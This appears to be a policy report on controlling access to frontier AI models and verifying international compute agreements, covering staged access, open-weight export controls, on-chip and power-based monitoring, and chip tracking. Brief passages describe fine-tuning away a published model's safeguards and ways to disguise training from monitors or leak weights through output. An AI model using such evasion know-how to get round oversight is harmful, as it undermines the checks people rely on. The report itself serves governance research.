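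Staged access lets the public use most of a model's abilities while only trusted users get the dangerous ones. The developer can monitor their use and withdraw access. But whoever chooses the users also decides whose networks become safer first. Glasswing began mainly with American companies, banks and agencies, plus the UK's AISI. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that in May, European banks, software companies and governments still could not test their defences against the model. The White House was reportedly wary of wider sharing, and TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the European Commission was told to ask Washington for permission.

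The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic offered it access in late May. The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much of the EU's systems the company could see, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The June order interrupted these talks. Even after the controls ended, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations for a time, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on restoring foreign partners' access.

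ENISA had received Mythos 5 by September 10, for defensive use only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic by then had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor AISI had. OpenAI had been quicker to give ENISA access. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra.

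| Organisation | Access in 2026 | Delay or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 from June 26 | Washington can change the list |
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview early on; a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later | No Mythos 5.1 as of September |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra by September 10 | About three months' wait for Mythos 5; no Mythos 5.1 at that point |
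| NATO | Member of Project Glasswing by September | Terms not public |
| European banks | None in May, when several US banks already had access | Later position unclear |

A regulator may be able to demand access instead of negotiating for it. The privacy association IAPP reports that the Commission said in the spring it would, if necessary, use the AI Office's enforcement powers to get access to Mythos once those powers began in August. The powers exist to check whether a developer complies with the AI Act, so it is unclear whether they would help a Spanish bank that wants to test its own network.

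### Published weights

The June order took effect within hours because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Had Anthropic published the weights on June 9, people worldwide would have had three days to copy them before the June 12 order, which could not have reached those copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that fine-tuning can remove a published model's safeguards. Anyone running a private copy could also leave out the classifiers that guard Fable 5.

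Open-weight models also limit what a state gains by restricting closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trails the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which implies that a restriction delays attackers by about half a year. Defenders can use that time to fix software, which is the idea behind Glasswing. A permanent ban on foreign access would add little protection once open models caught up, and American companies would keep losing customers.

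In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest is before publication, when a state can require tests or a licence. In the United States, this raises a constitutional problem. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably doesn't cover weights, but that restricting their release would still be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on expression before it occurs. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

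After an open model is published, a state can still regulate the companies that run it for others. Most people don't own the hardware needed to run a large model, so they rent it through a cloud service, which can identify customers, watch for attacks and refuse service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says that firms that provide access are often the best placed to deal with misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics also emphasises cloud services, identity checks and monitoring, and thinks the current debate overrates chip controls.

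These measures don't stop a group that has its own chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight H100s each would be enough to run it. Those sixteen chips are about 2% of the amount at which BIS's November rule requires a licence for a data centre serving Chinese customers. Chip controls can limit how many copies someone runs at once, but they can't prevent a small, skilled team from running a single copy.

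American rules also don't bind foreign publishers. Critics writing in Just Security argue that restricting American open models would steer the world's universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese ones. US officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models too, in retaliation for alleged distillation. An article in Tech Policy Press argues against such a ban, but supports requiring developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks.

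China could close this gap by restricting its developers from publishing open-weight models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If China did restrict publication, other countries' controls on closed models would delay access by much more than half a year.

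### Separate orders or a standing agreement

One government acting alone can move faster than a group, and it doesn't have to share sensitive intelligence. The German Marshall Fund piece describes existing multilateral export-control groups as too slow for AI because they have broad memberships, decide by consensus and take a long time to update their control lists.

It proposes a transatlantic working group that would settle disputes over access before they become public, and eventually a smaller coalition with common standards for access and safety. The allies have something to offer in return, since Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control parts of the chip supply chain. At a G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also asked for a US-led coalition with binding rules, including on access to advanced models. All three companies would benefit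 from predictable foreign markets.

The European Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, and a secure platform for testing them is due by the end of 2026. The platform might help with the dispute over what a developer can see in EU systems, though its design would have to satisfy both sides.

An agreement could create a common list of vetted organisations, so that a hospital network or central bank approved in one member country would not need separate approval from Washington. Members could also promise to notify one another of a suspension and share the evidence with each other's safety institutes. Under such an agreement, AISI could have tested the Amazon technique on Fable 5 and other models within days in June. If its results had matched Anthropic's, the allies would have had a strong argument for ending the suspension early. If AISI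 had found a broader bypass, they would have had reason to support the order and restrict comparable models from their own developers.

In return, the United States would give up the ability to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. Each additional user of a model like Mythos 5 would also add an account that an attacker might steal. Allies would probably insist on a guarantee that Washington couldn't cut them off at will, while Washington would want to keep the power to do so in an emergency. A suspension that expires unless other members confirm the evidence would be a reasonable compromise, but the US government would have to let foreign officials review a national security decision.

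## How could inspectors check what a declared data centre is doing?

Inspectors could already visit a declared data centre, count its chips and interview its staff. But nobody has yet built a complete system that could show a rival state, without revealing the models, data or code, that those chips were not used in a forbidden training run. Researchers have published several designs, and in 2026 they began testing parts of them, mostly on single chips.

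The same chips can train a lawful model or a forbidden one, and only the code and data differ. Inspectors could tell which is being trained by reading those files. But a government has good reason to refuse foreign inspectors access, because they might also copy the model's weights, which would let them run it. If the government offers its own summary of the files instead, the inspectors have good reason not to rely on it.

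### Snapshots, records and reruns

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a protocol that later designs build on. It assumes that a developer will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. It has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The copy goes to the developer's own storage. The firmware also logs a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
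2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the settings, the data in the order it used them, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of everything the developer owns. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the training record that accounts for them.
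5. Inspectors choose short segments of the record and rerun the training from one saved copy of the weights to the next. If the results are close enough to the saved copies, they accept the record and check whether the run broke any rule, for instance by adding up its compute.

The inspectors never see the files. The developer first gives them only hashes of the record, then loads the real files into a trusted cluster, a set of chips vetted by both sides, with no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, does the reruns and releases only the results. A state that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

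The weakest step is the rerun. Tiny differences in how chips calculate build up, so a rerun won't exactly match even an honest record. Inspectors have to accept results within some margin, which could let a forged record pass. Shavit adapted the idea from proof of learning, a method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to fool the original version. Checking compliance with a treaty is harder still, because the developer has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training.

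Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings by having the chip log a hash of them before training starts. A forger would then have to commit to a false record before knowing which weights the chip would log, which makes forgery harder but not impossible. In April 2026, Ansari still graded proof-of-training protocols as needing research and development.

### How many chips to check

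Suppose a developer misuses 1% of its chips and that checking any one of them would reveal it. A single random check misses with probability 0.99, so 300 checks all miss with probability

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

If 1% of the chips in a data centre are misused, inspectors who check about 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. About 300 checks are enough whether the data centre has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

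Worldwide monitoring is harder because one training run may use a much smaller share of all chips. A misused chip may also have logged nothing since the last inspection. For a run that lasts one inspection period, Shavit's formula becomes

checks needed = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − m × q),

where p is the desired chance of detection, m is the share of chips in the run, and q is the chance that a chip in the run logged at least one snapshot.

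Shavit's example assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A 30-day training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 1,290 of them, or 0.013%. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used throughout the run has a 95% chance of logging at least one. Inspectors would then need to check about 19,000 randomly chosen chips a month, or 230,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of detecting the run. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would require about 230 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021.

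The number of checks depends on how large the forbidden run is compared with the world's total computing power. Today's stock is about 15 million H100-equivalents, half the capacity in Shavit's example. With that stock, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need about 115,000 checks a year, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need a tenth as many. Both numbers would grow 2.6-fold a year if computing power kept growing at its recent rate.

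The protocol is also less likely to catch runs that end just above the threshold. A snapshot from before a run crossed the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs of at least twice the threshold. Inspectors could compensate by sampling as if the threshold were half as high, which would double the number of checks.

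### Why use several layers?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the developer described its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres (see the next section). A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. For example, even if inspectors could rerun the declared work perfectly, this would achieve little if the developer could train an undeclared model on the same chips at night.

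They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The chip signs a record of the code and data it ran | A rival may have designed or made the chip, and many flaws are impossible to fix after manufacture |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data moving between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
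| Analogue sensors | Meters outside the chips measure power or other signals, and a trusted cluster reruns declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors ask about a narrow, agreed list of subjects | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

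Several layers of checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. Three sensors of the same design might share a flaw and all miss the same violation. Baker and colleagues' layers rely variously on the chipmaker, separate equipment, and people.

The layers also protect one another. A state would need engineers to disable the logging on its chips, and any of them might disclose it. Developing a frontier model can involve many people; the published reports on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini models list 287 and 1,254 contributors, respectively. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI does more of the work.

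Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and install cameras can often do without technology that isn't ready. This makes an early agreement more practical, but only between governments willing to let inspectors in. In a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues propose a "digital perimeter" that would create a tamper-evident record of a cluster's traffic.

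### Accounting for the rest of the computing time

Reruns can confirm what a developer declared, but inspectors also need to know that the chips were not used for anything else. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95% of the chip-hours, the rest could perform only about 5 × 10^23. But twenty such data centres working together could reach 10^25 in a month using only unverified chip-hours, so inspectors have to add up these hours across a whole country.

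#### What power readings can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter puts some limit on hidden work. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a bound that, leaving out overheads such as cooling and the limit on chip capacity, is

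hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

Suppose a developer declares 10^25 operations, each of which could plausibly use between 0.5 and 0.7 units of energy. If each actually uses 0.5, the developer could use another 2 × 10^24 units without exceeding the plausible total. That is enough for 4 × 10^24 hidden operations at 0.5 units each.

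In tests on A100 chips, the worst-case bound on hidden work was 116% of the chip's full declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. The bound is cautious, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues ran in practice still hid work equal to 41% of capacity. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the bound fell as low as 5.9%.

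If these results carried over to the 10,000 H100s, which can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days at full capacity, power readings alone could miss a run of 10^25 operations. With reruns and the strictest conditions, at most about 1.5 × 10^24 operations could go undetected. This is good evidence for combining layers, since neither reruns nor power readings would be enough alone.

#### Recording what goes in and out

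*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a gateway that handles all data entering or leaving a data centre. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspectors. Later, the inspectors can pick a hash and require the developer to load the original data into a secure facility, where a rerun shows whether the declared work produced it. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

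Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, which only divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them and neither can control the result.

The gateway makes it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the data centre, but it doesn't prevent the training. A developer could still smuggle the model out by hiding it in ordinary output. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate, for a cluster of 200,000 chips, this would take under three days for a one-terabyte model. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage, because inspectors could then reject any output that didn't match a repeat run. The gateway is only a design, and a software simulation of it handled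 about 39 megabits per second, compared with 100,000 for a typical data-centre link.

### Telling training from inference

Some proposed agreements would restrict training but allow inference, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. Only training updates the model's weights. The update is limited by how fast the chip can move data in memory, so the chip draws noticeably less power during the update.

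In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

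They also tried four ways of disguising training. A classifier prepared for disguises, but not for the one being tested, caught at least 99% of cases for three of them and 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful one would be expensive.

Inspectors could more easily use the readings that chips already report. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari identified training from these readings with about 98% accuracy, but detection fell to 43% for the disguise that was hardest to detect. The owner's software also controls the readings and could replay old ones. An outside probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

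#### Looking for anything undeclared

A monitor can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, rather than learning what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

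The monitor's reliability depends on its reference recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the original 340 windows in the part of the reference that sets the alarm level, detection of the hardest case fell to zero, and the monitor gave no warning of the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recording and regularly test the monitor with training they knew about. Arms-control inspectors similarly have to show that a template is genuine before they compare a warhead with it.

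False alarms would also add up in a large data centre. If 10,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They could choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms at once, as would probably happen during a large training run, but nobody has tested this. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on a single chip.

#### One meter for a whole building

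In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step, then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The detector needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

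The detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

These results come from simulated power data, not measurements of a real data centre, and other workloads with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. Even so, the results begin to fill a gap. Ansari noted in April that no published study had measured how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

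#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakens all these methods because it mixes inference with training. Most of the compute can go into generating answers that are then graded, and this should look much like serving customers on a power meter. If one group of chips generates the answers and another updates the weights, a classifier might label most of the run as inference.

Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning in their recordings, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. Reinforcement learning also undermines Shavit's proposal for developers to commit to their training data in advance, because the model creates the data during training.

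Snapshots of a chip's memory may still help. A chip that only generates answers holds a copy of the model's weights, and if those weights keep changing, the developer has to explain why. Inspectors could also ask where the answers went, since answers to customers leave the data centre through its gateway, while answers used for training stay inside. The simplest solution may be to count all computing time, for both training and inference, so that inspectors don't have to tell them apart, but this would also restrict ordinary services.

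### Mechanisms built into the hardware

The methods so far mostly produce evidence. Some hardware-enabled mechanisms could also stop a chip from breaking the rules.

An offline licence gives a chip an allowance of computation. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority. The authority signs the number along with a new allowance, and the chip checks the signature before continuing. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence. In one design, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance.

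A bandwidth limit lets a small group of chips exchange data quickly with each other but restricts their connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need about six years to perform 10^25 operations, so a training run that large would have to combine many groups. A group writing 256,000 tokens of text a second would send only about one megabyte a second. One full update of a model with 100 billion parameters could be 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at that speed.

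The limit works less well if developers can train with fewer exchanges. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and that one run synchronised only every 38 minutes. Reinforcement learning may also work more easily over a low-bandwidth link, since much of what the groups exchange is text.

A secure enclosure puts a separate guard processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that detects intrusion. The guard processor monitors the data going in and out, keeps a record, and can block work that breaks the rules. If someone opens the case, the guard processor erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip.

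Ansari graded these and other mechanisms on a four-step scale in April 2026:

| Mechanism | Grade | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Takes many staff and can't be continuous |
| Telling training from other work | Currently deployable with cooperative owners; near-term against evasive ones | Disguised training |
| Bandwidth limits | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | Training methods that need less communication |
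| Secure enclosures | Requires research and development | Physical security and the cost of checking all traffic |
| Offline licences | Requires research and development | Tampering, and the time needed to replace old chips |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype resistant to tampering |
| Approval of each run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to manage the keys |

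The experiments since April strengthen the case for outside sensors more than for any other method, but they used single chips or simulated data, so they don't justify moving that method to "currently deployable" against a hostile state. The grades still look right for the mechanisms that treaties would need most, such as licences and on-chip counting. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about bandwidth limits, which they think need only minor changes to existing technology. This is partly because they would physically monitor the links between groups of chips instead of relying on a limit inside each chip.

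### Time and cost

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and inspections could start soonest. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months from cheap parts. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one kind of secure enclosure in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites other engineers who expect high physical security to take several years.

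Features built into the chip would take the longest to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, China may depend much less on the foreign chipmakers that would have to build in these features.

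Replacing existing chips would be faster but very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world's stock of AI chips is now several times larger than that four million. Outside sensors avoid this cost, though precise monitoring might need one for every chip. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Rerunning parts of a model's training to check it takes computing power, and each saved copy of a large model can fill terabytes. Shavit notes that developers would accept checks that add 1% to the cost of training much more readily than checks that add 20%. Nobody has measured how much the checks would add for a frontier run.

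### Espionage, tampering and sovereignty

A device that measures a chip closely enough to verify what it is doing may also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used similar physical signals to recover a model's design and weights. To reduce this risk, states could agree on one simple, open design, take apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden parts, and keep the devices off the internet. They could also limit how much detail the sensors record. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings per second, so inspectors may not need the detail a spy would want. How much a spy could learn from the less frequent readings is an open question.

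The results that leave a trusted cluster are easier to control. A simple "pass" or "fail" reveals very little, and the developer can monitor everything that comes out. But both sides have to trust the cluster's chips, and a country may suspect any chip its rival designed.

Owners could also tamper with their chips, which they hold for years. Security features have a poor record against determined attackers. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products for protecting data during processing and confirming that a chip is genuine. Ansari replies that chips need not be tamper-proof for verification, as long as tampering leaves marks that random inspections can find. A government laboratory might alter one chip without trouble, but for a large run it would have to alter thousands and hope that inspectors sampled none of them.

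Comparing a chip with untouched ones wouldn't reveal a flaw that someone adds at the factory, because every chip from that production line would carry it. The best protection is a second check that doesn't depend on the same manufacturer, such as a power meter or a network tap from another supplier.

Sovereignty is a stronger objection to licences than to sensors. A country whose chips need regular approval from abroad could lose AI services in its hospitals or military during a dispute unrelated to safety. Some designs would require a majority of several governments to approve a shutdown, but this would reassure a country only if it trusted that majority. Baker and colleagues mention a milder version in which a state licenses its own chips and foreign inspectors can see each licence but not refuse it. The inspectors could not stop a forbidden run themselves, but rivals seem much more likely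 to accept this arrangement than one that lets foreigners shut down their chips.

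## Can hidden chips and data centres be found?

A data centre with the capacity of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide. One with 10,000 usually shows up in satellite images unless its owner disguises it, while one with 1,000 looks much like any other commercial building. An agreement with a low compute threshold would therefore depend more on recording where each chip goes after it leaves the factory than on searching for buildings.

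Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under monitoring. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

- keeping monitored data centres within the rules (see the previous section)
- bringing newly made chips into monitored data centres
- finding existing chips that nobody monitors

One analysis concludes that as the compute threshold falls, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible before inspecting factories or monitored sites does. Inspectors at a factory or monitored site check chips they already know about. A lower threshold gives them more sites and potential violators to cover, which raises the cost, but each chip is no harder to check. To find hidden chips under a lower threshold, inspectors have to look for smaller sites, which leave fewer traces and are similar to a much larger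 number of ordinary buildings.

This comparison probably makes the monitored sites look easier to monitor than they are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that task to be solvable because governments can cut the power to a data centre if every other check fails. A government might leave the agreement rather than accept that. They don't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so an agreement could fail for political reasons before the threshold fell far enough to matter.

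### How many chips are there, and who has them?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 20.2 million H100s. Epoch AI traced the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s to an owning company. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, gives the same worldwide total for the end of March 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces chips only as far as the companies that own them, using sales revenue, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It doesn't list serial numbers or cover where the chips are. It also leaves out unsold stock, and its figure for China excludes smuggled chips.

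Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in three days. They would need about a gigawatt of power, so they would be hard to hide in one place, but a small fraction would be enough for a slower run.

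Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had found the data centres housing 15% of the world's chips. That figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database put the share at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

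Epoch AI, a research institute, roughly tripled its coverage of data centres in a year using mostly public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more. But it often learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, all of which a government hiding a data centre would try to prevent.

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI recognises an AI data centre from the air by a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful sign because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes (the times below assume 40% utilisation):

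| Capacity | Power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 1 month | 10 months | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 80 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A site with 10,000 H100s stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But a site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

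If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a violator needs either a site large enough to spot or years to train the model. If it is 10^25, a site with 1,000 H100s could reach the threshold within a year and might well escape notice. Some proposals cover much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring from 16 H100s, which is two standard servers.

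The limit of 10 megawatts comes from an open-source study by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis, and that agencies with better images may find smaller sites. The limit could also be too optimistic. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centre building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

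None of this accounts for owners who try to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret. Seismic sensors might detect the vibration of underground cooling machinery, but someone would have to suspect the site already and install the sensors nearby.

A violator could also spread the chips out. A hundred containers with 100 H100s each have the same total capacity as one 10,000-chip site, and none would look unusual. Linking them over ordinary internet connections would slow training, although methods that need less communication are improving. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to concentrate on tracking chips rather than buildings.

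### Power records, purchases and people

Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops. An electricity company would notice a new load of 10 megawatts, but couldn't tell from its size what was causing it. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 mining sites in the United States alone. Millions of commercial customers have loads comparable to that of a 0.1-megawatt data centre. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own generators wouldn't appear in the company's records.

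Power records and satellite images still work well together, because a data centre disguised as a warehouse may use far more electricity than a real warehouse would. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could also reveal a site that its owner never declared. But a state with its own suppliers could keep those documents secret.

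Inspectors also have to search sites they already know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how an owner might put undeclared chips among declared ones, build a secret room for them, or move them to another part of the site during an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking a facility's design. Inspectors could compare a data centre with its plans to look for hidden rooms.

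People may be the best source of information about small sites, although a small site employs fewer of them. Building and running a data centre involves electricians, cooling technicians and hardware sellers as well as AI researchers. *An International Agreement* proposes interviewing such people, protecting whistleblowers and running sting operations against anyone trading in unmonitored chips.

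The United States may soon pay and protect people who report export violations, under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). Such a programme works best where staff can contact the authorities safely. Someone at a secret government site in an authoritarian country would take a much greater risk by reporting.

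### Following new chips from the factory

If every new chip goes into a monitored data centre, hidden sites can't grow, and inspectors only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. Governments would normally refuse to let chips leave the system and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track.

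Tracking chip production is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Inspectors at a handful of chip factories, packaging plants and memory suppliers could cover nearly all production and compare records across sites. If a packaging plant received enough memory for 100,000 chips, shipped 92,000 chips and scrapped 5,000, it would have to explain what happened to the memory for the other 3,000.

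Tracking chips is laborious. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. A registry would replace much of this work with a record of each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. The owner would have to update the record after every sale, repair or move.

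Losing track of even a small share of chips would matter. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in a year from 20.2 million H100-equivalents, it would gain about 32 million. If 0.1% of those went missing, that would be about 32,000. A violator who collected them all could perform 10^25 operations in about nine days.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. The harder case is a known factory whose government keeps inspectors out. China makes its own AI chips, so tracking would have large gaps unless China joined. American controls on chip sales give it little reason to join.

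### Checking location by signal delay

A registry shows where a chip should be. A location check tests whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of one millisecond means that

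distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server sets a maximum distance between them, calculated as if the signal travelled at the speed of light. The chip is probably closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and rarely take a straight route. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

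Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a Singaporean server to a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds to travel there and back. If a chip registered in Singapore responds within five milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen. But a check with a 150-kilometre margin of error couldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore or across the border in Malaysia.

A slow reply proves little, since the network may just be busy. An owner can add delay to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing its key. With the key, a smuggler could leave a small device in Singapore to reply for a chip in China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by IAPS, a think tank that supports the method, finds it much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. IAPS also considers a software-only version feasible soon and relatively cheap.

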